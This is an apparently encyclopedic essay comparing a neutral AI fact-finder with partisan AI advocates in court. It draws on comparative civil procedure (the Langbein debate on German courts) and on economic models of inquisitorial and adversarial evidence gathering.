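# Neutral AI fact-finders and inquisitorial procedure as an alternative to partisan AI advocates

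## Judge-led fact-finding and the proposal for a neutral AI fact-finder

Before a court can apply the law, it has to establish the facts, such as whether a driver braked, whether a roof leaked before a sale, or how ill a benefit claimant is. In adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, and a mostly passive judge or jury decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, the court, or an official acting for it, directs the search for facts. Common-law countries such as England and the United States lean towards adversarial procedure, while most of continental Europe and Latin America lean towards inquisitorial procedure. AI gives this difference new importance because each party could use its own AI system to help find facts, or a single system could work for the court. A neutral AI fact-finder is a system that helps the court establish the facts and does not act for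 any party.

The word "inquisitorial" goes back to the medieval Church. From 1198 Pope Innocent III let church magistrates summon and question witnesses without waiting for a formal accuser. Modern judge-led procedure still lets officials investigate on their own initiative, but nineteenth-century codes limited their powers and strengthened the defence. Some scholars prefer to call the modern procedure "nonadversarial".

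No country's procedure is purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial. In France, even when a judge has investigated a criminal case, the prosecution and defence contest the evidence at trial. Italy added cross-examination to its criminal procedure in 1989. English civil courts can direct the parties to share one expert, and American federal judges can appoint their own experts. At New York City's Traffic Violations Bureau, the adjudicator questions the witnesses and sets the fine.

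### Three kinds of judge-led inquiry

People who propose to borrow from "the inquisitorial system" often run together three arrangements that give the court quite different powers.

In a German civil case, the judge decides which contested points need evidence, examines the witnesses and usually picks the expert. But the parties supply the facts, so if a buyer sues over a car's gearbox and never mentions the brakes, the judge does not investigate them. John Langbein, an American legal historian, made this arrangement famous among English-speaking lawyers by arguing that it works better than the American one.

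French criminal investigation goes much further. In serious or complex cases an investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) questions witnesses, interrogates suspects, orders searches and builds a written case file. The judge must look for evidence that clears the suspect as well as evidence that incriminates, but cannot open a case unprompted, and other judges conduct the trial. Few cases involve an investigating judge, although this is the figure most outsiders have in mind. In 2005 French investigating judges took on about 33,000 new cases, in a year with 1.1 million criminal rulings. West Germany abolished the office at the end of 1974, Portugal in 1987, Italy in 1989 and Switzerland in 2011. France has kept it, with reduced powers, even after the Outreau affair, a child-abuse case that ended in thirteen acquittals.

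Many administrative and family courts must establish the facts themselves, because the outcome affects the public interest or a person who cannot argue the case, such as a child. German administrative courts have to investigate on their own initiative and may go beyond the evidence the parties offer. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, works largely by letter. It asks the public body for an explanation, puts follow-up questions to the claimant, and holds a hearing only when the file is complete.

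What an AI fact-finder could do depends on the court's procedure. German civil courts already have a role for a neutral expert, but none for an investigator who chooses what to look into. Administrative courts have roles for both.

### An AI advocate for each side

The obvious use of AI in litigation is as a partisan advocate, a system that gathers evidence and argues for one party, and this requires no new office. The case for it starts with people who have no lawyer. In Canada, a party lacked one at some point in 65 percent of the family cases active in 2024 and 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*. Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court justice, told a conference in Oxford that free or cheap chatbots can already turn such a person's account of a grievance into a passable statement of claim (*AI and Civil Justice*, 2026).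 Bloomberg Government's *AI-Fueled Alternative Dispute Resolution Is Law's Next Frontier* describes a later stage, in which an AI agent interviews the claimant, gathers further information and researches the precedents. Such an agent follows its client's leads without having to convince an official that they are worth following, and the other side's agent has a strong incentive to look for its mistakes.

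The worry is that the two agents will not be equally good. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025) points out that represented parties can use AI tools that are often behind paywalls, without revealing it in courts that require no disclosure, while some judges have refused to read AI-written submissions from people without lawyers. Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, in *Force Multiplier?*, link the danger to uneven competence among lawyers. Markovic, in *Equal Justice and Generative AI* (2025), expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless courts adopt reforms, but he proposes trained helpers for unrepresented people and mandatory checks of facts and citations rather than a neutral AI fact-finder. These arguments are not yet supported by measurements. Briggs expects the same tools to transform access to justice for people without lawyers, and both effects could well occur together.

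More evenly matched advocates would still show the court only what helps their own side. Expert evidence is a familiar example. Reisinger's *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* describes American federal judges who faced questionable science from experts chosen by the parties, and who sometimes appointed a neutral expert to give the jury a point of reference. AI makes this kind of selection easier because small changes in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different results, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). A party could ask the same question in fifty ways and file the answer it likes.

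In the United States, draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without a human expert. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the responsible committee announced in May 2026 that it would gather more views instead of advancing the draft. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) describes one fear, that courts will either be overwhelmed by testing each item or settle on broad standards that admit too much AI evidence.

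Adversarial fact-finding is also expensive, and much of the expense falls on the court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million American federal civil filings and found that the rate of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33 percent before generative AI became widely available to 16.94 percent afterwards. The timing does not prove that AI caused the rise, but it fits what Briggs calls a coming "tsunami" of small and medium claims, each of which takes seconds to draft and far longer for a judge to read. Expert evidence was already expensive. Legal Futures' *Birss* reports that Lord Justice Birss, then deputy head of civil justice in England and Wales, said it very often took more time and money "than is sensible". A neutral fact-finder would not stop people from filing claims, but it could save money because one inquiry should cost less than two rival inquiries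 plus the judge's time in sorting them out.

### What a neutral machine would do

A human fact-finder decides which questions matter, searches for documents and witnesses, questions people, makes sense of technical material, weighs all of it and writes down the findings. The three neutral roles for AI take over different parts of this job.

An AI investigator would search for evidence itself. Suppose a claimant appeals against the refusal of a disability benefit. The system would request the medical records, find that two months are missing, ask the clinic for them, compare them with the assessor's report and draft questions for the assessor. It would take over the search and many of the small decisions about where to look next, which shape the case as much as the final weighing of the evidence does. A human official would still have to issue any order compelling disclosure, hear the claimant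 in person and decide the appeal.

A court-appointed AI expert would answer a technical question set by the court and search only for what the question requires. *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, a guide by the law firm McLane Middleton, gives a suitable example, which is whether a contract term is "industry standard". In the guide's example, a party offers the model's answer as evidence. In the neutral version, the judge would frame the question, and both parties would see the question and the answer. The nearest precedent is an American insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), in which the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked two chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. He suggested that judges might treat such answers as one data point among several on what words ordinarily mean. However, he was interpreting a contract and had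 not appointed an expert, so the case is more an example of a judge consulting a machine than of a machine giving expert evidence.

A commercial model used as an expert of this kind may answer the same question differently a few months later. Irrelevant remarks can also affect its answers. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an experiment by Carissa Chen in which telling a model that red is the best colour affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. A court could deal with the drift over time by fixing one version of the model and keeping a log, but that version would still be sensitive to the many irrelevant remarks in case files.

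A judge-side assistant summarises, researches or drafts for the judge. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, gives the example of checking applications for default judgment (judgment against a defendant who never responded) against a checklist. Some judges already use such tools, including a British tax judge who said so in a 2025 decision. Although the assistant formally finds no facts, it can influence the judge's findings, because a judge who reads a summary instead of a thousand pages doesn't see what the summary left out.

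### Who proposes it and who objects

Schwartz (2026) makes the most carefully worked-out court proposal in *The agentic referee*, which starts with disputes over discovery, the stage at which parties demand documents from each other. In her former court, the first free date for a motion was more than four months away. Under her plan, both parties agree to submit the dispute to an AI system, which reads the same papers the judge would have read and proposes a reasoned ruling on each request. Both sides receive exactly what the system produced and may object to any part, and the judge decides the contested points independently. This might reduce two hundred disagreements to a handful, and the proposed rulings would be checked by opposing parties, who have a strong incentive to find errors.

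She bars the system from investigating facts outside the record and leaves severe sanctions to a human judge. Her plan also assumes that the parties are represented and have roughly equal capacity, so it can't replace a judge's attention where one side is outmatched. Those unequal cases are the strongest reason for wanting a neutral fact-finder, and the plan leaves them out.

Others would give AI a larger role in the decision itself. Schwartz notes that the American Arbitration Association introduced a process in 2026 in which AI analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects machines to decide many routine cases, at first only where the parties agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he suggests that calculating personal injury damages is a likely candidate.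 *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promises arbitration by machine for half of the $10,500 that an unusually efficient human arbitrator might charge, but the paper is a sales pitch and the human figure is hypothetical. None of these proposals lets a machine search for evidence, so the AI investigator remains the least developed of the three roles and has no prominent supporter.

Senior English judges have mostly been reassuring about AI's effect on court-appointed experts. Sir Keith Lindblom, then senior president of tribunals, told expert witnesses in 2024 that AI would not replace them and that they would come to oversee its output, the Law Gazette reported. According to the Law Gazette, Vos told the same audience two years later that AI would increase their opportunities and that they remain responsible for every word of their reports.

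Briggs objects on different grounds. He thinks voters and taxpayers, not judges, should decide whether AI replaces judges, which he calls a "democratic question". He guesses that people would accept a robot's ruling on a second-hand kettle but would want a human where they might lose their home, liberty or access to their children. He also doubts that a litigant still has a human judge if the judge merely approves a plan and reviews a draft, and asks how judges who only review would keep their skills.

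A neutral AI fact-finder might also fail to reduce the inequality that prompted the proposal. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that parties who understand AI may gain an advantage in any process that AI runs. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* raises the related problem of persuadability. A decision-maker must be open to both sides' arguments without being swayed too easily, and researchers have only begun to study how easily language models are swayed. A rich party may pay for submissions tuned to the court's AI instead of a better advocate.

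Findings on whether judge-led procedure is more accurate are mixed, according to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), which draws on the legal research to redesign online reporting systems. The basic case for neutrality rests instead on cost, on evidence that has not been selected to favor one side, and on help for the weaker party.

### Party autonomy and capture

Those gains come with two possible losses. The first is party autonomy, the parties' power to decide what is in dispute, what is claimed and what evidence is offered. An investigator that follows its own leads may weaken that power in a way a partisan advocate does not. Two neighbours who want a ruling on who pays for a fence, for example, could learn that neither of them owns the strip it stands on. Schwartz and Vos both protect autonomy through consent, and Vos insists that people should give up a human decision only knowingly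 and after legislation. Yet he also predicts that acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" once parties see how much faster and cheaper the machine is, and consent given by habit does little to protect autonomy.

Another concern is capture, meaning control or lasting influence over a neutral body by an interested party, a supplier or a government. Someone who corrupts one side's advocate still has to contend with the other side's, whereas a single fact-finder presents only one target. Briggs points out that a few large, mainly American corporations own the platforms behind AI legal services, and that these companies take no judicial oath and owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. Vos calls it a "massively difficult question" whether a machine could ever count as the independent and impartial tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Adversarial procedure is also vulnerable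 if both advocates run on the same company's model, because whoever controls that company could influence both.

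## Should the court gather the facts? The dispute over German civil procedure

Long before anyone proposed a neutral AI fact-finder, lawyers were arguing about whether courts should leave fact-gathering to the parties. The best-known exchange in English began in 1985 with John Langbein's article *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*. He claimed that German civil courts are faster and cheaper than American ones, and make fewer factual mistakes, because the judge leads the gathering of evidence. Ronald Allen, an American law professor, published a rebuttal with three co-authors in 1988, and other scholars have since corrected both sides.

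### Langbein's argument

The argument begins with waste in American litigation. A jury can't come back every few weeks for months, so an American trial runs without a long break. Neither side can stop to look for more evidence, so each has to prepare in advance for whatever the other might raise. As Kötz (2003) describes in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*, lawyers prepare and question the witnesses before trial, then do it all again at trial. They can rarely tell early which facts will matter, so they investigate nearly everything, and each side pays for its own investigation.

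German civil courts have no juries, so the judge can spread a case over several hearings and take one issue at a time. Kötz gives the example of a seller who sues for the price of goods. The buyer answers that there was never a contract, that the goods were defective, and that the seller sued too late. The judge may start with whichever defence is most likely to end the case. If the judge starts with the time limit and the buyer is right, nobody has to examine the goods. Langbein added that a party surprised by the evidence can respond at a later hearing, so there is less need for a huge search for evidence beforehand.

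The judge also leads the questioning. A witness first tells the story in his or her own words, and the judge then asks questions to test it and fill the gaps. The lawyers question the witness last and usually ask little, partly because a long examination would imply that the judge had done the job badly. From time to time the judge pauses to dictate a summary of the testimony, which goes into the record in place of a full transcript.

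This way of questioning makes coaching witnesses less useful. An American lawyer has good reason to rehearse a witness, because the lawyer will ask the first questions and the opponent will then attack the answers. In Germany, a judge whom neither side controls asks the first questions. Langbein exaggerated when he wrote that German lawyers who contact witnesses out of court commit a serious breach of ethics. According to Kötz, a 1973 rule of the German bar advised against such contact except in special circumstances, and the bar's new rules of 1996 omitted that advice. Bohlander, in *The German Advantage Revisited* (1998), sees nothing unethical in the contact as long as the lawyer doesn't try to influence the witness. The main deterrent to coaching is that judges distrust a witness who has spent hours with one side's lawyer.

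### What the judge may look for

Langbein's description of the German judge as "digging for facts" drew the most criticism. Bernstein, in *Whose Advantage After All?* (1988), calls the investigating civil judge "a chimera". A party must name each witness and state which facts the witness is supposed to know. The court then lists those facts in an order, and the judge may not lead the witness beyond them. The judge must accept any allegation that the other side doesn't specifically dispute, even if he or she doubts it. There are exceptions for family cases, and a judge may consult an expert or inspect an object without a party's request.

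Allen had similarly argued that a court limited to what the parties offer is looking for "formal truth" and not for what really happened. Kötz admires Langbein's article but agrees that the parties gather the facts. In his account, the judge's power begins afterwards, when the judge decides which evidence to hear and in what order. Kötz and Bernstein conclude that German civil procedure is adversarial and that "inquisitorial" misdescribes it.

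Bohlander had been a trial judge in the German town of Meiningen, and his account supports the critics on this point. The code of civil procedure allows a judge to visit the scene of an accident or consult public documents unprompted. In practice, judges nearly always order the parties to produce such material. Unless the pleadings indicate that a document exists, a court will almost never look for it, and a judge who did so might face a request to step down for bias.

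The lawyers don't search much either. Bohlander says that in his time as a judge he never saw a lawyer do serious investigative work. They waited for the court to point out what was missing, which it has a duty to do, and then asked the client to look. He says the judge guided the lawyers in most cases, whereas Langbein had pictured lawyers guiding the judge towards promising lines of inquiry. German civil procedure is therefore a useful precedent for an AI system that sorts and tests what the parties supply, but it offers very little evidence about an AI investigator.

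Kötz defends American discovery, despite its excesses, in private lawsuits that also enforce public policy, such as claims about unsafe products or illegal price-fixing. The plaintiff in such a case may need documents that only the defendant holds, and Kötz doubts that a judge or court official would search for them as thoroughly as the plaintiff's own lawyers. He thinks the German method works best in private disputes over fairly small sums, where it takes a little more of the judge's time but saves a lot of the lawyers' time.

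### Choosing the decisive issue

Allen also asked how a judge can know at the start which issue will decide the case. If the judge is only guessing, the guess may influence everything that follows.

Bohlander answers that much of the order follows from the legal rules on who must prove what. He imagines a driver who sues for DM 25,000 in repairs after a collision. The defendant denies driving the other car and disputes the right of way, the ownership of the damaged car and the cost of the repairs. The plaintiff names witnesses to show who was driving and who owns the damaged car, but offers no evidence of the cost. The judge will dismiss the claim without hearing any witnesses, since it would fail even if they proved everything else. If the plaintiff has offered evidence on every point, the judge hears the evidence about the accident before the evidence about the damage. If the plaintiff's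 witnesses are unconvincing, the defendant's witnesses don't have to testify.

So the judge's first view of the case is based on more than a hunch, although Bohlander accepts that the decisive facts may change as evidence comes in. Kötz's example of the seller leaves more room for judgment, because the judge has to estimate which of three defences is most likely to succeed.

Willkie's *Introduction to German Civil Procedure* (2023), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that parties shouldn't expect to present their full case at the hearing, because discussion is usually limited to the issues the court finds relevant. It says that most commercial disputes are decided on the written pleadings alone, and that courts hear witnesses only if their evidence could decide the outcome. This saves a great deal of time, but a judge who misreads the file may never hear the witness who would have corrected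 the mistake.

### Prejudgment and dictated testimony

Allen thinks an active judge is likely to prejudge the case. Gross (1987), in *The American Advantage*, quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's well-known version of this worry, that an investigator's preliminary diagnosis tends to become a fixed conclusion. Gross calls this a reasonable hypothesis without evidence behind it. He thinks the opposite may be equally likely, because a judge who can ask questions can test a first impression, as a good doctor does, while a passive judge has to wait for someone else to test it.

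Allen did have some evidence about one part of the judge's work, the dictation of testimony. He used Caesar-Wolf's study of how German judges do this to argue that judges may distort what witnesses said or even lead them to a statement that fits the judge's own view.

Bohlander admits that judges often "polish" a witness's wording to spare the witness embarrassment and produce a readable record. He considers this questionable but harmless as long as the meaning stays the same. The court must read or play the statement back, and the witness and the parties may suggest changes. However, if the judge dictates the statement onto tape in front of the parties, as was normal in the 1990s, they can waive this step, and Bohlander says they usually do. They can still ask for corrections when the written version arrives, but because the court never recorded the witness's actual words, they can check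 it only against their memory and notes.

Bohlander's reply therefore answers Allen's objection less well than he suggests. Bohlander's confidence that polishing rarely changes the meaning is also a judge's opinion of his own profession. Kötz mentions another risk, that a witness who tells the story without interruption may invent details to fill gaps in memory and make the story coherent.

### One hearing or many

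Langbein called German procedure "episodic" because the court holds as many hearings as it needs. Under the code, a court should deal with a case in a single hearing if possible, and it may refuse evidence that arrives late. According to Bohlander, this rarely happens because appeal courts accept a refusal only if the judge first warned the parties about every gap in their case and did everything reasonable to make up for the delay. If the judge gets this wrong, the appeal court will almost always send the case back, so most trial judges have stopped taking the risk and let a case continue for as long as the parties bring new material.

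Langbein therefore described German practice correctly but was wrong about the code. The practice seems to have lasted, since Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, reports that German courts usually take evidence on a separate date from the first hearing. This suggests a limit on how much time an AI system could save. A model might identify the decisive issue in minutes, but the case would still drag on if the parties could keep adding evidence and the judge were afraid to refuse it.

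### Whether courts should be efficient

Gross accepts that German courts are cheaper and quicker than American ones, and thinks they are probably more consistent, but he questions whether this makes them better. Slow, expensive courts discourage people from suing, so people settle many disputes by other rules, which may be more sensible than the law. One of his examples is a study of cattle owners in Shasta County, California, who dealt with trespassing animals by local custom and paid little attention to their legal rights. Another is the insurance adjusters who settled small car-accident claims by rough rules of their own, because going to court would have cost more than the claims were worth.

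Bernstein admits that he isn't entirely convinced by his own argument. The main weakness he sees is that high costs help whichever party can better afford them, and delay helps the defendant, who keeps the money in the meantime. He adds that expensive courts move the expense elsewhere rather than saving society money. American businesses pay lawyers to write very long contracts in the hope of staying out of court, and their customers bear part of the cost.

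AI may settle part of this disagreement by removing the deterrent. If a chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, as Briggs expects, many people who would once have dropped the matter will sue, whether the court is adversarial or judge-led.

Gross's other objection is harder to answer. The German system concentrates fact-finding in a small, specialised group of officials, and he argues that concentrated systems are harder to set up, fail more completely and take longer to repair. He quotes the Italian scholar Mauro Cappelletti, who said, "The Italian legal system is like the German, except that it doesn't work." Incompetent or dishonest judges with this much control would do more harm than a changing set of advocates and jurors. Langbein himself admitted that he would be uneasy about giving more power to the judges of Cook County, Illinois, where he was likely to end up in court and where some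 judges had turned out to be crooks.

Bernstein thinks this exaggerates the concentration of power, because German judges depend on the parties for facts and witnesses and because appeal courts can correct abuses. The first check would also apply to a neutral AI fact-finder limited to the parties' evidence, but not to an AI that investigated for itself. If many courts used the same AI investigator, their fact-finding would be far more concentrated than Gross had in mind.

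### What researchers have measured

There are few good figures for testing the argument about efficiency. Spamann's *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement* compares common-law and civil-law countries using World Bank and hand-collected data. It found no systematic difference between the two groups in the complexity, formality, duration or cost of trial court procedure. On a subjective measure of how well contracts can be enforced, common-law countries scored better than civil-law countries in the French tradition but worse than those in the German and Scandinavian traditions.

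This doesn't refute the narrower claim that litigation is cheaper and quicker in Germany than in the United States, which Bernstein thought no unbiased observer would dispute. Spamann's groups are broad, and each contains good and bad courts. But if an active judge were enough to make litigation cheap, it should have been cheap in the civil-law group as a whole. The split between French and German systems also suggests that how well a country runs its courts matters more than who asks the questions. The enforceability measure is subjective, so the ranking may partly reflect reputation.

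*A Comparative Law Experiment* (Murray, 1998) describes a more direct comparison, in which students in Murray's Harvard Law School seminar tried the same simulated case under American and German rules in the spring of 1997. In the case, a student named Cluney injured his back when the car he was riding in hit another at a junction in Maine, and he sued the other driver. She was certain she had stopped at the stop sign, but a neighbour had seen her enter the junction without stopping. The driver of Cluney's car admitted doing fifty miles per hour where the limit was twenty-five.

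The lawyers in the American trial received a complete file with witness statements and pretrial testimony. Those in the German trial started with their own client's account and public records such as the police report. Each trial had its own team of student lawyers, who logged their hours. The same students played the witnesses and fact-finders in both trials, and Murray presided over both. The participants noted how fair, accurate and efficient each procedure seemed.

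Murray used one set of facts and one body of law, which removed much of what confuses comparisons between countries. But the fact-finders in the second trial already knew the story, and the witnesses had already rehearsed. The American team also began with a finished file, so its logged hours excluded the work of producing one, where Langbein expected the largest savings. Murray warns that one simple simulated case can't show that either system has an advantage, and he calls the numbers interesting but perhaps not statistically significant.

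Langbein's claim that German courts get the facts right more often is plausible but unproven, because nobody has usable figures on accuracy in real cases. Gross explains that courts rarely learn afterwards what happened, so outsiders can't count their mistakes. A fair comparison would also have to include the disputes that settle or never reach a court, which are the majority.

### What an AI fact-finder could carry into another system

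Some of Langbein's critics replied that American culture ruled out German methods. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, rejects this as an excuse for ignoring the faults of American procedure. Kötz takes culture more seriously, but much of his explanation rests on particular institutions such as the jury. An explanation based on institutions is more practical for a court considering AI, because the court can check which of them it has.

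It is unclear how much of the German advantage depends on a career judiciary. Gross thinks the system needs well-trained, honest officials. Bernstein replies that intelligent people learn neutral questioning quickly, and points to American commissions of inquiry such as the one on the *Challenger* disaster, whose members managed without special training. He may be right about the questioning, but German judges also have to explain in writing which facts they consider proven. When Bohlander wrote, before a 2001 reform changed German civil procedure, a party could also often appeal on the facts and have the witnesses heard again. Using an AI fact-finder doesn't in itself give parties such an appeal. In a court where appeals are mostly about law, a mistake in choosing the decisive issue could easily become permanent.

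Germany's cost rules wouldn't transfer either, though they may matter less than Langbein believed. He argued that making the loser pay encourages settlement, but Allen countered that ninety percent of American civil cases settle without that rule. In explaining why German cases settle, Bohlander gives more weight to the parties' wish to avoid a long wait and to lawyers' fees, which are no higher for sitting through the evidence than for settling before it.

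The ordering of issues is the easiest part to carry over. An AI system could list what each side has to prove, which of those points the other side disputes, and what evidence each has named. In Bohlander's collision case, the list would show, before the court summoned any witnesses, that nobody had offered proof of the repair costs. Both parties could check the list against their own pleadings, and the judge could override it. The court would have to sit without a jury and be able to adjourn between issues, but it would not need a new kind of judge. English civil courts would mostly qualify, because they rarely use juries except where someone's reputation is at stake.

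An AI system could also improve on the German record of testimony. If the court kept a full recording and transcript, a judge could use a summary and the parties could check it against what the witness said. That would answer much of Allen's objection to dictation, although a judge might still read only the summary.

The protection against coaching is the least certain of these benefits. A court could let an AI system draft the first questions for each witness, so that neither side's lawyer sets the direction of the questioning. But if the lawyers then cross-examined in the American way, they would still have reason to prepare their witnesses. And if the court used a commercial model, a lawyer could run the same model beforehand and rehearse the witness on the questions it was likely to produce.

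## One neutral investigator or two advocates: economic models and experiments with people

Langbein and his critics had no usable figures on how often real courts get the facts wrong. Economists have tried to work around this lack of data with mathematical models of a trial. They specify what each person knows and wants, work out how everyone would behave, and calculate how good the judge's decisions would be. Psychologists started earlier, running experiments in the 1970s with mock disputes between students. In most of the economic models, "inquisitorial" means that a neutral person searches for the evidence. German civil judges hardly ever do this, so the models fit an AI investigator better than a German civil court.

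### What a judge can learn from silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asked whether an arbitrator should investigate a dispute alone or let the two parties make their cases. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even though he assumed that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. A party in this model may have no evidence, or may withhold what it has, but can't misrepresent it (Vaccari, 2021, *Competition in Signaling*).

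The advantage comes from what the arbitrator can infer when a party offers no evidence. If a landlord who keeps every invoice can't produce one for a boiler repair, the repair probably never happened. Shin calls this allocating the burden of proof, which means that if neither side proves anything, the party more likely to have found proof loses.

A simplified example, inspired by Shin's model but not taken from it, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the plaintiff and the defendant are each right in half of all cases. Proof of the truth always exists, nobody can fake it, and each party shows the judge only proof that helps its own side. A plaintiff who is right finds the proof 80 percent of the time, and a defendant who is right finds it 40 percent of the time.

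In 1,000 such cases, the plaintiff is right in 500 and proves it in 400. The defendant is right in the other 500 and proves it in 200. In the remaining 400 cases neither side proves anything, and the defendant is right in 300 of them. A judge who knows these rates will rule for the defendant whenever neither side has proof, and will be wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, or 10 percent.

Suppose instead that a neutral investigator does the searching and finds the proof 60 percent of the time, the average of the two parties' rates. This also leaves 400 cases without proof, but each side is right in half of them, so the judge can only guess and gets 200 wrong, or 20 percent of all cases. An investigator who finds the proof 90 percent of the time leaves only 100 cases to guesswork, which cuts the error rate to 5 percent. To match the two parties' error rate, the investigator has to find proof 80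 percent of the time, as often as the better-informed party.

The parties' advantage in this example depends entirely on the judge's inference. If the judge tossed a coin in the silent cases, the error rate would be 20 percent, the same as with the weaker investigator. If the judge mistakenly held silence against the defendant, it would be 30 percent. A judge can easily guess who has better records when an employee sues a large employer, but not when two drivers sue each other. The inference is riskier still when people don't have lawyers, since they may not know that a document matters and so leave it out.

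The parties must also differ in how much they know. If each found proof 60 percent of the time, the judge would learn nothing from silence, and the error rate would again be 20 percent. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Shin (1996) attributes the adversarial advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. He finds no such effect for the arbitrator's information.

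However, a judge can also learn from a neutral investigator's failed search. In the example, a neutral investigator who found 80 percent of the proof favouring plaintiffs and 40 percent of the proof favouring defendants would also produce an error rate of 10 percent, as long as the judge knew both figures. A court could estimate such figures for an AI investigator by testing it on old cases in which the evidence later came to light. The judge would then know, for example, that a failed search for hospital records means more than a failed search for evidence of a spoken promise.

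The parties' success rates are also fixed in the example, although the burden of proof can affect how hard people look. Stephenson (2011) argues in *Information Acquisition* that a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty will work harder to gather evidence if the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt than if it is the balance of probabilities. But if the standard is too strict, the person who has to meet it may give up.

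### Why one searcher may stop early

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to motivate people to find evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes and extends the model from *Advocates*. In this model, a decision-maker can move in one of two opposite directions or leave things as they are. There may be good reasons for either move, and finding them takes work. The decision-maker can't verify how hard anyone has searched, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

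This is a problem if one person has to search for both sets of reasons. If the searcher finds evidence for both sides, the evidence cancels out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are, just as if the searcher had found nothing. A searcher who has already found something for one side can therefore lose by looking further.

Suppose, for example, that each search costs £1,000 worth of work and has an even chance of finding evidence, and that an official receives a bonus whenever the evidence leads to a move in either direction. An official who searches for only one side earns the bonus half the time. Searching for the other side too costs another £1,000 but leaves the chance of a bonus unchanged, because the two sets of evidence cancel out in a quarter of cases and neither search finds anything in another quarter. No bonus of this kind, however large, makes the second search worthwhile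 for the official.

With two advocates, the decision-maker can promise each one £4,000 if the decision goes her way. An advocate wins when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. Her average pay is therefore £1,000, which is enough to cover the work, so both advocates search.

Beniers and colleagues found that this becomes more expensive if the search takes time. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best cancel it out, which leaves the status quo in place. She will stop searching unless the decision-maker also pays her for that outcome, but then both advocates can earn money without searching. One solution is for the advocates to search in turn, so that the second one's pay can depend on what the first has found. Many European governments prepare budgets in roughly this way. A spending ministry makes the case for more money, and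 the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. Searching in turn takes longer or, if time is short, makes each side's search less thorough.

The argument for advocates is weaker if the court can observe the search. Stephenson points out that someone who can observe effort can reward it directly, for instance by giving a diligent agency more freedom to decide. A court could keep a log of every search an AI investigator ran, which it can't do with a human official's thinking. From the log, the court could tell that the system had looked for evidence on both sides, but not whether it had looked in the right places. The developer would still have to train the system to seek the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of AI systems that argue against each other, describes this as the problem that debate is meant to solve.

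A court can also divide a search without appointing advocates. Stephenson imagines a decision that depends on two pieces of information. Together they are worth 10 units to everyone involved, but one alone is worth only 3, and each takes 6 units of effort to find. A single official won't look for both, because that would take 12 units. If two officials take one piece each, and each expects the other to search, both gain by searching. The benefit disappears if they are looking for much the same thing, which Stephenson thinks is more common, because each can then leave the work to the other. His reasoning suggests giving two neutral experts different questions, such as how a crash happened and how badly it injured the plaintiff.

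### When the parties can exaggerate

Shin suspected that his result depended on evidence nobody could fake. Vaccari tested this with a model in which both parties know the truth and can misstate it, but a bigger lie puts a bigger burden on the party telling it, which could be the work of fabricating evidence or damage to the party's reputation.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a factory's emissions are above a legal limit. The neighbours want a high figure and the factory wants a low one. If the true figure is far above the limit, the lie the factory would need to win would hurt it more than winning would help, so both sides report the truth. Close to the limit, small lies can change the result, and both sides often exaggerate. In the simplest version of the model, where neither side has an advantage, the judge follows whichever report is further from the limit. The judge therefore makes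 most mistakes in close cases.

These mistakes limit how well the adversarial procedure can do in Vaccari's model. A neutral investigator who nearly always obtains an accurate measurement can do better, provided that lying has some finite cost. This result holds even though Vaccari favoured the adversarial procedure by assuming that both parties know the truth and can't stay silent. He did not show how accurate a real investigator would have to be to do better.

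The example with 1,000 cases gives a rough idea of what forgery could do. Suppose a plaintiff without proof can forge it successfully one time in three, and only a defendant with genuine proof can expose the forgery. The error rate rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent. A neutral investigator would then do as well as the parties by finding proof about 67 percent of the time, instead of 80. AI could increase this effect by making forgery easier. Vaccari mentions deepfake videos as a technology that changes how easy it is to lie, but leaves the question to later research. The calculation also assumes that forgeries don't fool the investigator, but a forged invoice in a company's files could easily mislead an AI system that searched them.

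Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, studied an arrangement closer to a German civil court, in which the judge has no evidence of her own and decides only whether to hear the parties. The parties dispute an amount of money. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating costs extra. If the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, they never both do. When the true amount is close to what the judge already expects, neither party testifies, and the judge makes a small mistake. When it is further away, the party who benefits testifies and exaggerates, and the judge corrects for the exaggeration.

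In this model, the better procedure depends on how much accuracy matters. The judge-led version does better when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can skip testimony and save the expense, and when it matters a great deal, because the judge can require testimony in every case. Between these extremes, letting the parties decide whether to testify can be better, since they usually do so only when the judge's guess would be badly wrong.

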